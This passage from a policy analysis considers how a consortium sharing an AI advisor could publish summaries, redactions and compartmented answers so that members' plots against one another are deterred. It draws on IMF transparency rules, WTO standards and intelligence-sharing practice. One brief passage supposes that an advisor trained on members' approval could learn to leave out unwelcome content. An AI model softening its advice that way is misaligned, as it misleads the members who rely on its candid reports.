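In the simple model, with its usual invented values, immediate disclosure deters only if the chance of an effective response is above about 71 per cent. If everyone who recognises the harm responds to it, readers must recognise more than about 71 per cent of harmful requests from the summaries alone. If only nine in ten of them respond, the figure rises to 79 per cent. The model uses a 90 per cent chance of a response to the full text, so summaries can miss about a fifth of the cases that the full text would have caught and disclosure will still deter.

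Whether it does so depends on the wording. Here are five possible summaries of request C, from the vaguest to the most detailed.

| Summary | What the target can tell | What bystanders learn |
|---|---|---|
| A member asked about raw materials | Nothing useful | Nothing useful |
| A member asked about the graphite market | Somebody is interested in its input, perhaps only to buy some | Very little |
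| A member asked how to buy control of graphite refineries | A takeover is possible, though it may be ordinary business | That refineries may be worth buying |
| A member asked how to gain hidden control over another member's graphite supply | Somebody is planning to harm a graphite buyer | That such a plan may be possible |
| The same, adding that the plan is to buy two indebted refineries through intermediaries | How the plan works | How to copy it |

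The first two would fall far short of 71 per cent. The third is hard to predict, because manufacturers often buy their suppliers. The fourth would probably be enough, because it discloses the input, the intention to control another member's supply, and the secrecy. It omits the names of the refineries, the prices and the order of the purchases, but the target can see the danger without them. The fifth would help the target choose a response, but it would also reveal most of the plan to the eight bystanders.

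A careful asker would split request C into innocent-looking questions, and the staff can't report a purpose that no single question reveals. They could instead summarise a series: "Over three weeks, one member asked fourteen questions about graphite refiners' debts, owners and customers." A diligent purchasing department could ask the same questions, so readers might recognise a plot only half the time. That wouldn't be often enough to deter plotters by itself, but it might lead the target to look for a second supplier.

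World Trade Organization law has a standard for summaries that a consortium could borrow. When a government investigates whether foreign firms are selling goods at unfairly low prices, the firms and their competitors submit confidential business figures that the other side may want to contest. Article 6.5.1 of the Anti-Dumping Agreement requires whoever submits such information to provide a public summary detailed enough to permit "a reasonable understanding of the substance". In exceptional circumstances a party may claim that its information cannot be summarised, but must explain why.

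By this standard, "a member asked about raw materials" is clearly inadequate for request C, and the fourth wording is adequate. For request B, "a member asked for the weak points of its own grid and received a list of sites and repairs" would probably be adequate, even though it names no site. The exception for information that nobody can summarise is riskier, because the sender of request C would be among the first to claim it.

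In a trade case, the other side knows there is a dispute and roughly what it is about, so it can complain that a summary gives too little detail. The target of request C, however, doesn't know it has anything to complain about, so a consortium would need someone else to apply the standard before publication.

### How the IMF edits its advice

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) is probably the closest real institution to a shared advisor that publishes edited answers. It belongs to its member countries, reviews their economies and lends to those in difficulty. Its staff write reports on each country for the Executive Board, whose directors represent the members, and the IMF publishes nearly all of them afterwards. The IMF's *2024 Review of the Fund's Transparency Policy and Open Archives Policy* (2024) describes a tension between the organisation's role as a trusted adviser, which requires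 it to keep members' confidences, and its role as a global watchdog, which requires it to be candid and to be seen as candid.

The IMF's *2026 Guidance Note on the Fund's Transparency Policy* (2026) sets out what a country may ask the staff to delete before publication. The material has to meet all the conditions for one of two main categories.

- **Market-sensitive material** must not already be public. It must matter to markets in the near term and be specific enough to create a clear risk of a disruptive reaction. Most examples concern exchange rates, interest rates, banks or a government's ability to pay its debts.
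- **Policy intentions** must not already be public either. They must consist of operational details of a policy that the government means to carry out, and early disclosure must seriously undermine its ability to do so.

Political embarrassment is not a ground for deletion. The staff's own views, projections and recommendations are rarely specific enough to qualify as market-sensitive.

The country that the report covers usually requests deletions, though another country mentioned in it may occasionally do so. The team that wrote the report handles the request, and a separate department has to approve it. Disagreements go to the IMF's management, and the staff have to give reasons for any refusal. Countries should normally send requests within a week of the Board's discussion, and the staff don't consider any that arrive more than 28 days after it. The staff may reword a sentence to keep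 harmless material that would otherwise be deleted with the sensitive part, but they may not add substance or mislead the reader. If deletions would damage the credibility of the whole report, the Managing Director has to recommend against publishing it.

These rules would work fairly well for requests A and B. An unpublished battery formula or a list of weak substations is specific, and disclosing it would do obvious harm. But request C also meets every part of the IMF's test for policy intentions. It contains operational details of the asker's plan, nobody else knows about them, and disclosure would seriously undermine the plan. A consortium that copied this rule would have to exclude plans aimed at another member from it, and somebody would have to decide which plans those are.

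A consortium should also be wary of copying the IMF's rule on consent. A country can refuse to let the IMF publish its report, but the IMF assumes consent unless the country objects or asks for more time before the Board finishes its discussion. A country that asks gets 14 days and can extend this to 28, after which the IMF again treats silence as consent. Some countries have opted out of this arrangement and must agree explicitly. If a country refuses, the IMF posts a notice of the refusal. Countries that want to borrow have a stronger reason to agree, since the Managing Director will generally not recommend a loan unless the borrower agrees to publication.

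Most countries agree to publication. From 2014 to 2022 about 96 per cent of country papers were published, according to the IMF's 2024 review, and 11 countries accounted for 63 per cent of those that weren't. Papers came out an average of 16 days after the Board discussed them, compared with 33 days in 2009–12. About 12 per cent took more than 28 days. In about nine out of ten of these late cases between 2018 and 2022, the staff had no requests for changes left to settle on day 28, so the IMF concludes that slow consent was probably the main cause of long delays.

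In the model, sixteen days of editing would raise the recognition rate that readers need from about 71 to about 72 per cent. This is encouraging for redaction, since the increase is small and the text would be carefully edited. A right to refuse consent would do far more harm, because the sender of request C would use it.

### What the deletions removed

Fast publication is of little use if the important parts have been removed. In *IMF Modifies Disclosure Policy to Address Deletions, Delay* (2005), the journalist Toby McIntosh describes a 2005 IMF staff review of changes made to published reports. More than a third of the reports contained substantive changes. Deletions made the text less candid about 60 per cent of the time and significantly altered a key message in 5 per cent of cases. More than half the time, they concerned the IMF's own assessments, analysis and recommendations. The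 staff admitted that they had tended to accept governments' views of what was market-sensitive.

How much this weakens deterrence depends on how often it hides the harm from readers. If redaction hid the harm in 5 per cent of the cases that readers would otherwise have caught, the chance of an effective response would fall from 90 to about 86 per cent, and the model would still predict deterrence. If every loss of candour hid the harm, the chance would fall to 36 per cent, and the asker would go ahead. A softened phrase about a weak bank doesn't usually hide the weakness altogether, so 5 per cent is probably the better guide to what readers of IMF reports lose.

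The share of answers whose key message is altered by redaction may be a poor guide to what readers would lose, because the members asking for deletions would not be typical. Suppose that one answer in a hundred is harmful and that its asker always gets the crucial passage removed. Redaction could then alter a key message in as few as 1 per cent of answers and still cause readers to miss every plot.

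The Board tightened the criteria after the 2005 review, but problems remained in 2009. Mannathoko, in *Transparency Policy*, a background study for the IMF's evaluation office, reports that about one in four deletions and corrections did not clearly follow the rules and toned down the message. Countries with large voting shares or their own Board director were responsible for a disproportionate share of these. Staff examined 30 of the most heavily corrected reports from 2006–08. Reports on countries with their own director averaged seven corrections outside the rules, while reports on other countries averaged one.

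Those 30 reports were extreme cases, so the gap across all reports may have been smaller. The gap is still a bad sign for a consortium in which one member might hold 52 per cent of the votes, as in Forethought's plan, because the staff would find it hardest to refuse redactions from the member best able to carry out request C.

The IMF's *2013 Review of the Fund's Transparency Policy* (2013) found that the share of published staff reports with deletions had roughly doubled, from about 10 per cent to 21 per cent in 2009–12. Much of the increase came from passages about banks and the rest of the financial sector, at a time when many banks were in trouble. Advanced economies now had the highest rate, at about 35 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for low-income countries. Even as deletions became more common, more of them followed the rules, and staff judged only about 5 per cent to be doubtful.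 A rule that protects sensitive material will lead to more deletions in a crisis, when readers have most reason to want that material.

By 2014–22 the share of country papers with deletions had fallen to about 12 per cent. The IMF thinks this is mainly because information about banks had become less sensitive since the financial crisis, and perhaps because members had become more comfortable with publishing it. It approved about 64 per cent of the deletion requests from its country teams. When staff re-examined a sample of recent cases, they found two deletion requests, or 5 per cent, that they might have decided differently. That implies a sample of only about 40 requests, and the staff were reviewing their own organisation's decisions.

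Opinions about fairness have also improved, though national authorities are more positive than Board directors. In the 2024 review, 96 per cent of authorities thought the IMF applied the rules evenly, while 37 per cent of directors thought it did not, down from half in 2013. The directors see the requests and decisions for every country, so their doubts are worth taking seriously.

### Does publication make advice blander?

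Counting deletions can't show what the staff never wrote. Critics of publication have long argued that advisers leave out anything awkward when they expect the public to read their work. If so, a consortium could publish faithful summaries of answers that were already missing their useful parts.

Most of the evidence comes from surveys of the IMF's mission chiefs, who lead its teams' visits to countries. In 2005, more than a quarter of respondents said they had withheld information or significantly diluted messages on issues central to the IMF's concerns. In 2008, 40 per cent said the prospect of publication limited, to some degree, their ability to write a candid report. Half said so in 2011, but almost all of those surveyed that year said they were largely or completely candid when talking to the authorities. This suggests that publication affects written reports more than conversations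 with the authorities.

Governments gave a similar account. In the 2008 survey, 92 per cent of the authorities that responded thought the reports were candid enough, but 44 per cent also said the IMF delivered more candid messages separately. In an earlier evaluation, some officials said they had withheld data from the IMF or avoided certain subjects because they feared the information would reach the Board or the public.

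Mannathoko also describes a 2002 comparison that seems to point the other way. Staff found little difference between 117 published and 97 unpublished reports in how many sensitive issues they covered. However, the staff conceded that they had not compared how the reports covered those issues. A report could mention an overvalued currency in one mild sentence or devote three blunt pages to it, and both would count as coverage. The unpublished reports are also an imperfect comparison because their writers may have expected publication, in which case both groups would be equally bland.

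The surveys have weaknesses too. Only about half the mission chiefs answered in 2009, and those with complaints may have been more likely to reply. In an evaluation of exchange-rate advice, more than 40 per cent of staff said that coverage suffered from the expectation of publication or from the need to stay on good terms with governments. The second pressure would exist without publication, because an adviser who has to go back to the same finance ministry next year has a reason to be polite even in a secret report.

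Allowing deletions may make the original text more candid, because its writers know they can remove a dangerous passage later. The IMF's 2009 review concluded that, overall, the rules on changes had helped keep the original reports candid. In the 2024 review, most mission chiefs thought that looser rules would make it harder to resist unreasonable requests and lead to negotiated, less candid reports. So a narrow right to delete is probably better for candour than either no right or a broad one.

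Publication probably makes the IMF's written advice somewhat blander and moves some of the frank advice into private conversation. An AI advisor has no career to protect or finance minister to placate, but if its developers trained it on members' approval, it might learn to avoid the kinds of sentence that members want removed. Sealing the full answer before anyone edits it would keep later changes out of the record, but it wouldn't correct a bias from training.

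The members themselves are a larger source of blandness, since they can leave details out of their questions or ask a private AI system instead. Using a private system would be the consortium's equivalent of talking privately after a meeting, and no log would contain the exchange.

### Why somebody else should read the original

When the IMF deletes a passage from a published report, its Board still has the full text. Staff send the Board a memorandum listing each deletion. They also send an annual report that covers every deletion request they assessed and gives the reasons for approving or rejecting each one. A director who thinks a deletion hides something important can therefore compare the two versions.

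The public can't do this. In 2005 the directors considered telling readers more about the changes made to published documents, but most preferred a general statement of the policy, according to the IMF's notice of their discussion (2005). The 2026 guidance note has such a statement near the front, saying that the policy allows certain deletions from published documents. This protects secrets well because it doesn't indicate whether a particular document has changed, but it also doesn't help a reader who suspects that one has.

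The consortium can't simply copy the Board's practice. The IMF deletes passages to protect a country from financial markets and the public, but directors from the other member countries still read the original. In the consortium, the sender of request B most wants to hide the answer from the other members, so whoever reads the original would have to work for none of them.

The model gives some idea of how much such a reader could add. Suppose that the asker writes its own summary of request C, and that it is misleading enough for members to recognise the harm and respond only 20 per cent of the time. An independent reader compares a share a of all summaries with the originals on the day of publication. When the reader checks the summary of a harmful request, the chance of an effective response is 90 per cent. The overall chance is then

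q = 0.9a + 0.2(1 − a)

For q to exceed 71 per cent, a has to be above about 73 per cent, which means the reader would need to check nearly three-quarters of all summaries. If the reader checked only one in twenty, q would be 23.5 per cent, and the asker would have to lose about 326 units from exposure instead of 40.

An AI system could perhaps do that much reading, but it seems easier not to let the asker write the summary. The IMF's practice is a good precedent. Its staff write the report and are not allowed to share most drafts with the government concerned, which can then ask only for limited changes. If the consortium's staff or the advisor wrote the summaries, the independent reader could concentrate on the passages that askers wanted to remove.

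Keeping the originals also lets an organisation find mistakes years later and reconsider old deletions. IMF staff could tell in 2009 that one change in four was doubtful only because they had a record of what had changed. If a country consents to publication long after a deletion was approved, the IMF may check whether the passage is still sensitive. A consortium could do this routinely and restore the redacted parts of request B once the grid operator had made its repairs.

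### When harmless summaries add up

The staff may judge each summary correctly and still reveal a secret. Imagine that the consortium publishes these three summaries in one month, without names:

- A member asked how long large transformers take to replace.
- A member asked how to run hospitals for a week without mains power.
- A member asked how to protect equipment on a coastline from flooding.

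Each summary reveals little on its own. But readers who know that one member asked all three questions can guess that it has a vulnerable substation by the sea and no spare transformer, and can probably guess which member it is. If each summary fits half the members, independently of the others, three summaries reduce ten candidates to about one.

The IMF's criteria apply to one passage at a time and depend on whether that passage is already public. A consortium would also have to consider what readers could work out by combining a new summary with everything already published. It could test this by giving a separate copy of an AI system the new summary and all the earlier ones, and asking it to identify the asker and reconstruct the original answer. If the system came close, the staff would have to cut more. A rival with extra information, such as a good map of the asker's grid, might still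 work out more than the system did.

Statistics have the same weakness, and having so few members makes it worse. If the consortium reports 40 questions about power grids in March, and nine members add up their own questions and get 12, they know that the tenth asked 28. Statisticians often add random noise to published totals to prevent this. Differential privacy, a mathematical standard for such protection, limits how much any one participant's data can change the probability of any published result. It works best with very large groups, where the noise needed to hide one person barely affects the total. To hide 28 questions out of 40, the noise would have to be so large that the published figure might be anything from about 12 to 68. Repetition also weakens the protection. If the staff published the same total sixteen times with fresh noise each time, readers could average the results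 and cut the typical error to a quarter.

A gap can be informative if the staff redact mostly when there is something to hide. Suppose that one member in ten has a serious weakness in its grid, and that the staff redact the relevant paragraph for 80 per cent of those members and 5 per cent of the others. A reader who sees a gap can then raise their estimate of the chance of a serious weakness from 10 to 64 per cent.

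If the staff removed the same paragraph from every answer about a grid, readers would learn nothing from the gap. The IMF similarly requires its staff to remove certain results of its government debt assessments from country reports, including those of the near-term risk assessment, whether or not they are alarming. But uniform deletion also removes a lot of harmless material. The IMF had published about 150 of these assessments by May 2024. In a review that year, it found no sign so far that the missing parts were market-sensitive, but it wanted more experience before drawing a conclusion.

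For request C, the consortium wants readers to be able to link related questions. The fourteen questions about graphite look suspicious only when somebody can see that they came from one member. A permanent label such as "Member 4" on every summary would show this, but it would also let rivals identify the member behind request B by connecting the transformer, the hospitals and the coastline. Without any label, both members are harder to identify. The consortium could instead give the linked questions only to the independent reader, who would publish a summary of the whole series if it seemed to be aimed at another member. This would protect request B much better than a public label, provided the independent reader can distinguish a plot from ordinary purchasing.

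## Answers visible only to some members

The independent reader works for none of the members, so it can't sign a new graphite supplier or stop trading with a plotter. A compartment shows the full text, on the day of the answer, to a few members who can take such steps. Everyone else gets a summary or nothing. Whether this deters request C depends mainly on who those few members are.

### Need-to-know and originator control

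Intelligence services have shared secrets with selected partners for decades. One of the two principles they rely on is need-to-know, under which people receive a secret only if their work requires it. The February 1946 security rules for British and American codebreakers (Department of Defense copy, 1946) limit all references to the intelligence to people who need it for "the proper performance of official duties". The Department of Defense's *NATO Security Briefing* reminds American staff that neither rank nor a high clearance entitles them to see NATO secrets.

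Under originator control, whoever supplied information decides who else may receive it. Privacy International's *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* (2018) quotes a version of this rule from a 1961 security agreement between the United States and the United Kingdom, which the campaign group obtained through a lawsuit. Under the agreement, a government that receives information may not pass it to another country without the supplying government's prior consent, or use it for any purpose other than the one for which it was given. An accompanying letter adds a promise to respect patents, copyrights and trade secrets.

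Limiting how readers may use an answer would suit request A. Another member could read the battery answer to check that it was harmless, but would have to promise not to use it to build a battery. The promise would be hard to enforce, because if that member's own batteries improved the following year, nobody could easily prove where the idea came from.

The two principles can also conflict. The target of request C needs to know about it more than anyone else, but if the plotter counts as the originator because they asked, the target can read the answer only with the plotter's permission.

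### How the Five Eyes and NATO restrict their secrets

The Five Eyes are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence from intercepted communications. Their arrangement grew out of a 1946 agreement between Britain and the United States, now called UKUSA. It was extended to Canada in 1948 and to Australia and New Zealand in 1956, according to *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010), a press release from the NSA, the American agency that intercepts foreign communications.

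Members of the group share with each other by default. Newsday's *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published* quotes the duty to pass on intelligence routinely, without waiting for a request. Under the *UKUSA Agreement* (1955), however, the two countries exchange related material from other sources only where it serves a technical purpose and does not harm national interests.

The NSA's draft of November 1945 has a useful rule for exceptions. Either country could withhold information about its methods if its special interests required this, but it had to notify the other and describe the information well enough to convey its significance. A consortium could require the same, so that members outside a compartment would at least know that it existed and roughly what it covered. The draft's weakness is that the withholding country judged whether its own description was good enough. Two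 close allies might accept that, but a plotter in a consortium would mislead the other members by describing its answer about graphite as a routine purchasing matter.

The founders were much stricter with outsiders. Newsday reports that both countries agreed not to tell any third party about the pact, and that GCHQ, the British interception agency, did not officially acknowledge it until 2006. An appendix released by the NSA required Britain to seek American views before starting arrangements with further Commonwealth countries, whose agencies had to accept the agreement's main terms. Having to seek a partner's views is weaker than needing its consent, but a country that relied on American intelligence would presumably have been reluctant to ignore American views.

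The rules could also vary by subject. Under a 1950 arrangement in the State Department's historical records, Britain and Canada could exchange American military information without asking Washington first, except on the defence of the Western Hemisphere. They were to exchange documents written entirely by the United States only in exceptional circumstances.

Even close allies keep some things from each other. The NSA's *Revision of Appendix "J" to the UKUSA Agreement* contains an American memorandum, marked "U.S. EYES ONLY", about how to reply to the British on changes to the agreement.

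American agencies now use standard markings for such limits. "NOFORN" means that no foreign government may see a document, and "REL TO" comes before a list of the countries that may. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees these agencies, gives them guidance on foreign-release markings in *Application of Dissemination Controls*. Another marking, "ORCON", invokes originator control. ODNI's *ICPG 710.1* says that the originator keeps "knowledge, supervision, and control" of where the information goes, and that anyone who wants to pass it on needs permission in advance. Agencies are supposed to use ORCON sparingly.

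NATO applies originator control mostly to information leaving the alliance. Under *C-M(55)15* (1972), the Cold War edition of NATO's security policy, a member's secrets could circulate within the alliance on a need-to-know basis without reference to the originator, though they remained the originator's property. People and organisations outside NATO can receive NATO information only with the originator's approval, according to the Department of Defense briefing. NATO also has a "Commercial" marking for proprietary business information in unclassified documents, which would suit request A.

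A consortium that copied NATO could let any of its ten members read an answer if they needed to, and stop them only from passing it outside the consortium. That would work well for an outside threat to all ten, but poorly for request B, because the readers the asker most fears are other members.

### Who owns an AI's answer

An advisor's answer has no obvious originator, because the asker supplies the question and often some private data, while the advisor writes the text and may also use other members' data.

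One solution, based on British practice, is for the consortium to treat the advisor as its contractor and itself as the originator of every answer. According to the UK government's *Protecting international RESTRICTED classified information* (2020), only the government or international organisation that owns information can be its originator. A contractor that produces a secret document under contract does not become its originator. The asker would still control the facts it put into the question, such as its grid diagrams, but not the advisor's conclusions.

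This would stop the sender of request C from vetoing readers. The sender of request B would be less comfortable with it, because the advisor's list of weak substations is more dangerous than most of the diagrams it is based on. The consortium would also have to depart from the British rule for its member firms, because they have their own secrets to protect.

The British guidance also says that only the originator can decide whether a marking is still valid, and that anyone who thinks a marking is wrong must consult the originator. If the asker were the originator, a viewer who suspected the asker of using a compartment to hide a plot would have to raise that suspicion with the asker.

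Answers that combine several members' data are harder to handle. Under ODNI's *ICD 710*, American markings carry over into any new document that includes the marked information, unless the originator agrees otherwise. Suppose all ten members give the advisor data under originator control, and one answer draws on all of it. If each member would agree to wider release 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all ten would agree about 35 per cent of the time.

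Under the American rules, authors should avoid mixing marked and unmarked information in the same portion of a document, which limits this problem. The advisor could do the same with files that members attach to a question. It probably couldn't do so with its training data, because nobody can reliably trace a particular sentence to one member's contribution. Members may therefore have to choose between withholding data from training and giving up originator control over it.

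### How many viewers are enough

If each of n viewers independently recognises a harmful answer and contests it with probability p, the chance that at least one does so is

q = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.4, q is 40 per cent for one viewer, 64 per cent for two and 78 per cent for three. In the simple model, q must be at least about 71 per cent at the usual values, so three viewers would be enough, provided they see the answer within about four and a half months.

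Each extra viewer adds less deterrence than the one before, but also adds another government or firm that may leak. The table below assumes that each viewer has a 5 per cent chance per year of leaking an answer, either deliberately or through a spy. The third column also assumes that 30 per cent of harmful requests are disguised well enough to fool every viewer, so viewers' chances of catching a request are no longer independent. Each viewer still catches and contests 40 per cent of all harmful requests.

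| Viewers | Chance of a response if viewers are independent | Chance of a response if they share a blind spot | Chance of a leak within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 5% |
| 2 | 64% | 57% | 10% |
| 3 | 78% | 64% | 14% |
| 5 | 92% | 69% | 23% |
| 9 | 99% | 70% | 37% |

With the shared blind spot, even nine viewers don't reach 71 per cent. Members could easily share a blind spot if they all used similar AI systems to read the answers, since a disguise that fooled one system would probably fool the rest. Adding one viewer who uses different methods would then help more than adding several who use the same ones.

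The figure of 0.4 may be too high. The model's usual chance of a response is 90 per cent under full publication, when nine other members can read the answer. If those nine respond independently, each has only about a 23 per cent chance of responding, and a compartment would need five viewers rather than three.

A small group may also be unable to impose the full penalty. If the asker's penalty for exposure to a few members is 20 units instead of 40, the required q rises to about 83 per cent, which takes four viewers at p = 0.4.

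### Members who would not object

States choose partners for intelligence sharing partly by judging who is likely to betray them. *Defection and Hierarchy in International Intelligence Sharing*, by the political scientist James Walsh, lists several forms of betrayal. The sender can fabricate intelligence, leave out inconvenient parts or exaggerate its reliability, and the recipient can pass it to someone else or employ a spy who does. One precaution is to share only on subjects where the partners' interests closely align. Even rivals can sometimes do this, and Walsh mentions that the United States and China exchanged signals intelligence on the Soviet Union during the Cold War.

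For a consortium, this precaution protects secrets but weakens deterrence. The asker's closest allies are the safest readers of request B but also the least likely to object to request C. If the asker can choose the viewers, it will choose three allies, and the chance of a response will fall to about zero.

Drawing the viewers by lot would be better. Suppose three of the other nine members are allies who would never object, and each of the remaining six contests a harmful answer with probability 0.4. Three viewers drawn at random then give an average q of about 62 per cent, which is too low, while four give about 72 per cent. The draw would have to happen after the advisor had answered, because otherwise the asker could wait until its allies were the viewers.

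Choosing viewers by lot can still leave out the target, which has by far the strongest reason to object. If each of the eight bystanders had only a 10 per cent chance of contesting request C, q would be 57 per cent with all eight viewing. If the target had a 70 per cent chance because it knew its own stocks and contracts, q would be 70 per cent with the target alone. Adding one neutral viewer with a 40 per cent chance would raise that to 82 per cent.

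Members will not easily agree to let an opponent read an answer, even if the consortium's staff handle secrets well. *Intelligence‐Sharing in the European Union* (Walsh, 2006) found that three EU institutions gave national agencies useful technical channels for sharing intelligence but did not overcome members' mistrust of one another's interests, which held back sharing. The study is twenty years old, and these arrangements may have improved since.

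Carnegie and Carson found that governments share more once an international organisation can protect their secrets, but in their cases the organisation kept the evidence from other states. A compartment is closer to the EU institutions that Walsh studied, because it gives the evidence to other states.

### Reading an answer without being able to act on it

In the simple model, exposure ends the asker's advantage. That may not happen if the target is outside the compartment and the viewers are not allowed to warn it. The asker then keeps an advantage worth 100 units and faces a penalty of at most 40, so it will go ahead even if every viewer is certain to recognise the plot and impose the penalty.

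The viewers may be unable to punish it either. Walsh explains that allies find it hard to damage a cheating partner's reputation, because they keep the details of their sharing secret and would have to reveal some of them to make the accusation. A viewer of request C would have the same trouble, because to persuade the other members to suspend the asker, it would have to tell them what was in an answer they are not allowed to see.

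The chance that a viewer contests a harmful answer is its chance of recognising the harm multiplied by its chance of then acting. A viewer with a 0.4 chance might recognise the harm 80 per cent of the time and act on half of those occasions. If secrecy rules cut the chance of acting to one in ten, each viewer has only an 8 per cent chance of contesting the answer, and three viewers give a q of about 22 per cent. If viewers have a safe, confidential way to object and use it nine times in ten when they recognise harm, a single viewer gives a q of 72 per cent, which is just enough. The consortium would therefore gain more by making it easy to object than by adding several viewers who can't easily do so.

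Originator control can also shut out investigators. Privacy International reports that governments have treated oversight bodies as third parties, so a domestic watchdog needs a foreign agency's consent to read what that agency has shared. The group thinks such consent is unlikely and suggests an explicit exception to let oversight bodies in both countries review shared information. Privacy International campaigns for stronger oversight and does not say how often agencies refuse, but the problem follows quite directly from the rule. A consortium would need the same exception for its auditors and independent reader, and should write it into the founding agreement, before any member has information it wants to keep from them.

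Members who can see an answer and act on it may do so even when it is wrong. Privacy International cites the case of Maher Arar. Canada produced inaccurate intelligence about him, which later reached the United States. The American government detained him for 12 days and then sent him to Syria, where he was tortured. A ban on passing secrets to third countries does not stop an authorised recipient from misusing them.

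When only some members can see an answer, one of them might mistake ordinary graphite purchasing for a plot and cancel a contract with the asker. The asker would never learn why, and members who cannot see the answer could not correct the error. The consortium could reduce this danger by telling the asker who has read its answer and letting it reply before anyone imposes a penalty. These steps would also give a real plotter some warning, so the consortium should let the target protect itself before taking them.

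### When access becomes leverage

A member that decides who may read valuable secrets has influence over everyone who wants to keep reading them. Walsh argues that states often manage the risk of betrayal through hierarchy, in which one dominant state interprets the agreement, monitors its partners and punishes those that cheat. The partners accept this in return for intelligence, aid or protection.

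Walsh's main cases are American cooperation with Britain and West Germany in the early Cold War. West Germany was a valuable partner, but American officials feared that it might make a deal with the Soviet Union to reunify the country, and that its security services were full of spies. In an interview titled *Intelligence Sharing*, published by the Oxford Research Group, Walsh says the United States paid for most German intelligence activities and placed its own people on the German service's staff. This allowed the United States to watch the service closely and threaten to withdraw support.

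Cooperation with Britain looked much more equal. Walsh chose this case because hierarchy seemed least likely, but he still found that the United States had considerable direct and indirect control over its British counterpart. Britain also hoped to get American help with atomic weapons by sharing its intelligence. In 1952, after years of resistance, it adopted American-style background checks on officials. Two British diplomats had recently defected, and Washington had made clear that Britain would need such checks to get information about nuclear weapons.

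Much of the evidence comes from declassified American documents, which are good evidence that the United States used access to influence its allies. It is less clear that the sharing would have failed without this control, since in both cases a powerful common enemy gave the partners a reason to cooperate.

In a consortium, a member could use the same influence to keep others quiet. Suppose a bystander would gain 5 units from exposing request C, but the asker also controls a compartment worth 1 unit a month to the bystander. If the bystander expects to lose access for six months or more after exposing the request, it does better to say nothing. The pressure would grow if members came to rely on one another's compartments and cut back their own research, much as Walsh says that allies become more vulnerable when each specialises in part of the work.

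Hierarchy would be most dangerous if the dominant member sent request C. In Walsh's account, subordinate states give up the right to retaliate and accept that the dominant state may punish them. Under Forethought's plan, the United States could win any simple-majority vote alone. If such a vote decided who could enter each compartment, the United States could remove any viewer that objected.

Walsh notes that dominant states also have to reassure their partners, partly by making themselves dependent on those partners. Forethought's proposal to split the encrypted model among the founders would create some of this dependence, because the largest member could not run the advisor alone. But the smaller members would be very unlikely to shut down a system they use every day over one suspicious question about graphite. A fixed right to read certain compartments would protect them better, provided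 the member asking the question had no vote on removing another member's access.

### Choosing the viewers

Including an opponent in a compartment makes it much better at deterring request C, but may drive away the senders of requests A and B. With the values used earlier, the sender of request B would take its question to a private system if it expected more than 10 units of harm from sharing the answer. Suppose that each neutral viewer adds 2 units of expected harm and a hostile neighbour adds 12. With three neutral viewers, the expected harm is 6 units, so the sender asks the shared advisor. If the neighbour replaces one of them, the expected harm rises to 16 units and the sender goes elsewhere. If the compartment included a direct competitor of request A's sender, that sender would lose its head start on the first day.

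Since the asker will disguise request C, the consortium could decide who sees an answer based on what the answer describes. Each member could read any answer that describes its own assets, supplies or people.

Request C would then go to the graphite buyer. Request B describes the asker's own grid, so no other member would see it. Request A describes only the asker's laboratory results and a new chemistry. Competitors might lose sales because of it, but that would not entitle them to read it before the embargo ended.

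This rule also helps against a plotter that submits a neighbour's grid as its own. The answer would go to the neighbour, which would learn where its grid was weak and who had asked. Even if the plotter renamed the substations, an advisor that had seen a map of the region could probably recognise the layout.

If the staff wrongly concluded that an honest asker's grid belonged to its neighbour, though, they would hand the neighbour an attack plan. They should therefore let the asker prove ownership before they release anything, for instance by showing an engineer the control room.

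Some answers concern several members. If the answer to request B reveals a fault in a common make of transformer, other owners have a claim to that part of the answer but not to the map of the asker's substations. If the consortium marked each paragraph separately, as American agencies do with their documents, it could give those owners only the warning. A general question about refiners' debts would go to every member that buys graphite. Honest askers would lose little from this, although buyers might guess that someone was planning a large purchase and increase their own orders first.

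The target may be too weak to respond by itself. A small member that sells most of its exports to the asker might contest request C only 30 per cent of the time. The consortium could also show the answer to two members drawn by lot from those with no close ties to the asker. If each of them would contest it 40 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one of the three does so would rise to about 75 per cent. The consortium would add these viewers only when an answer described somebody other than the asker, so they would not normally see request B.

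Firms complicate the choice of who sees an answer, because a firm's owners or home government may see whatever the firm sees. The industrial annex to the 1961 agreement normally excluded firms under the ownership, control or influence of a third country from classified contracts, with exceptions made case by case. A consortium could apply a similar test before admitting a firm to a compartment. The test would be awkward to apply to a firm that is itself a target. A foreign-owned battery maker needs the warning about its graphite as much as any other battery maker, so the consortium may have to send it a short notice instead of the full answer.

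The best way around these rules would still be to split a plot into general questions. An answer about how to inspect refinery accounts describes no particular member, so it would have no viewers. The target could learn of it only from the public notice or the independent reader.

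## Disclosure only when a dispute arises

Under dispute-triggered disclosure, a member that suspects a plot against it can file a complaint asking the consortium to open the suspect's records. If nobody complains, requests A and B stay as safe as they would under full confidentiality. Request C, the secret hold over another member's graphite, also stays hidden until its target finds a reason to complain.

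A consortium that adopts this rule has to decide:

- who may complain, which could mean only the member that fears harm, any member, or the consortium's own auditors as well
- what evidence a complaint needs
- who reads the disputed answer first
- how much of it the consortium then releases, and to whom
- what happens if the asker refuses to cooperate.

The asker can't destroy a properly sealed record, but can refuse to explain what it did with the answer or to hand over its own files.

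### A well-kept secret raises no suspicion

A complaint needs suspicion, and the graphite buyer will not complain about a plan it has never heard of. Suppose it becomes suspicious four times in ten, and three-quarters of its complaints lead to an effective response. The chance of a response, q, is then 0.3. In the simple model, with an advantage worth V = 100, even immediate disclosure deters only if

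0.3 > 100/(100 + S)

The penalty for exposure, S, would have to rise from 40 to about 233. Members who would hesitate to punish a major power at all are unlikely to impose nearly six times the usual penalty.

That calculation gives the target only one chance to become suspicious, at the start. A real scheme would leave traces over time, for instance when a refinery changes hands or a supplier stops returning calls. Let c be the chance each month that the target complains and gets an effective response. The asker earns g a month until that happens, so the scheme is worth

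W = (g − d·c·S)/(1 − d(1 − c))

This is negative when d·c·S is greater than g, that is, when the expected penalty from carrying on for another month exceeds the month's gain. With the usual values of g = 2, S = 40 and d = 0.98, c has to be above about 5.1 per cent a month, or nearly an even chance within the first year. If c is 1 per cent, S has to be above 204.

So the right to complain deters much better if it never expires, provided the records last too. If the consortium deletes them after a fixed time, an asker who reaches that point without a complaint keeps the advantage permanently. Even with c at 10 per cent, about twice the minimum, the consortium would have to keep records for about 16 months to deter the request.

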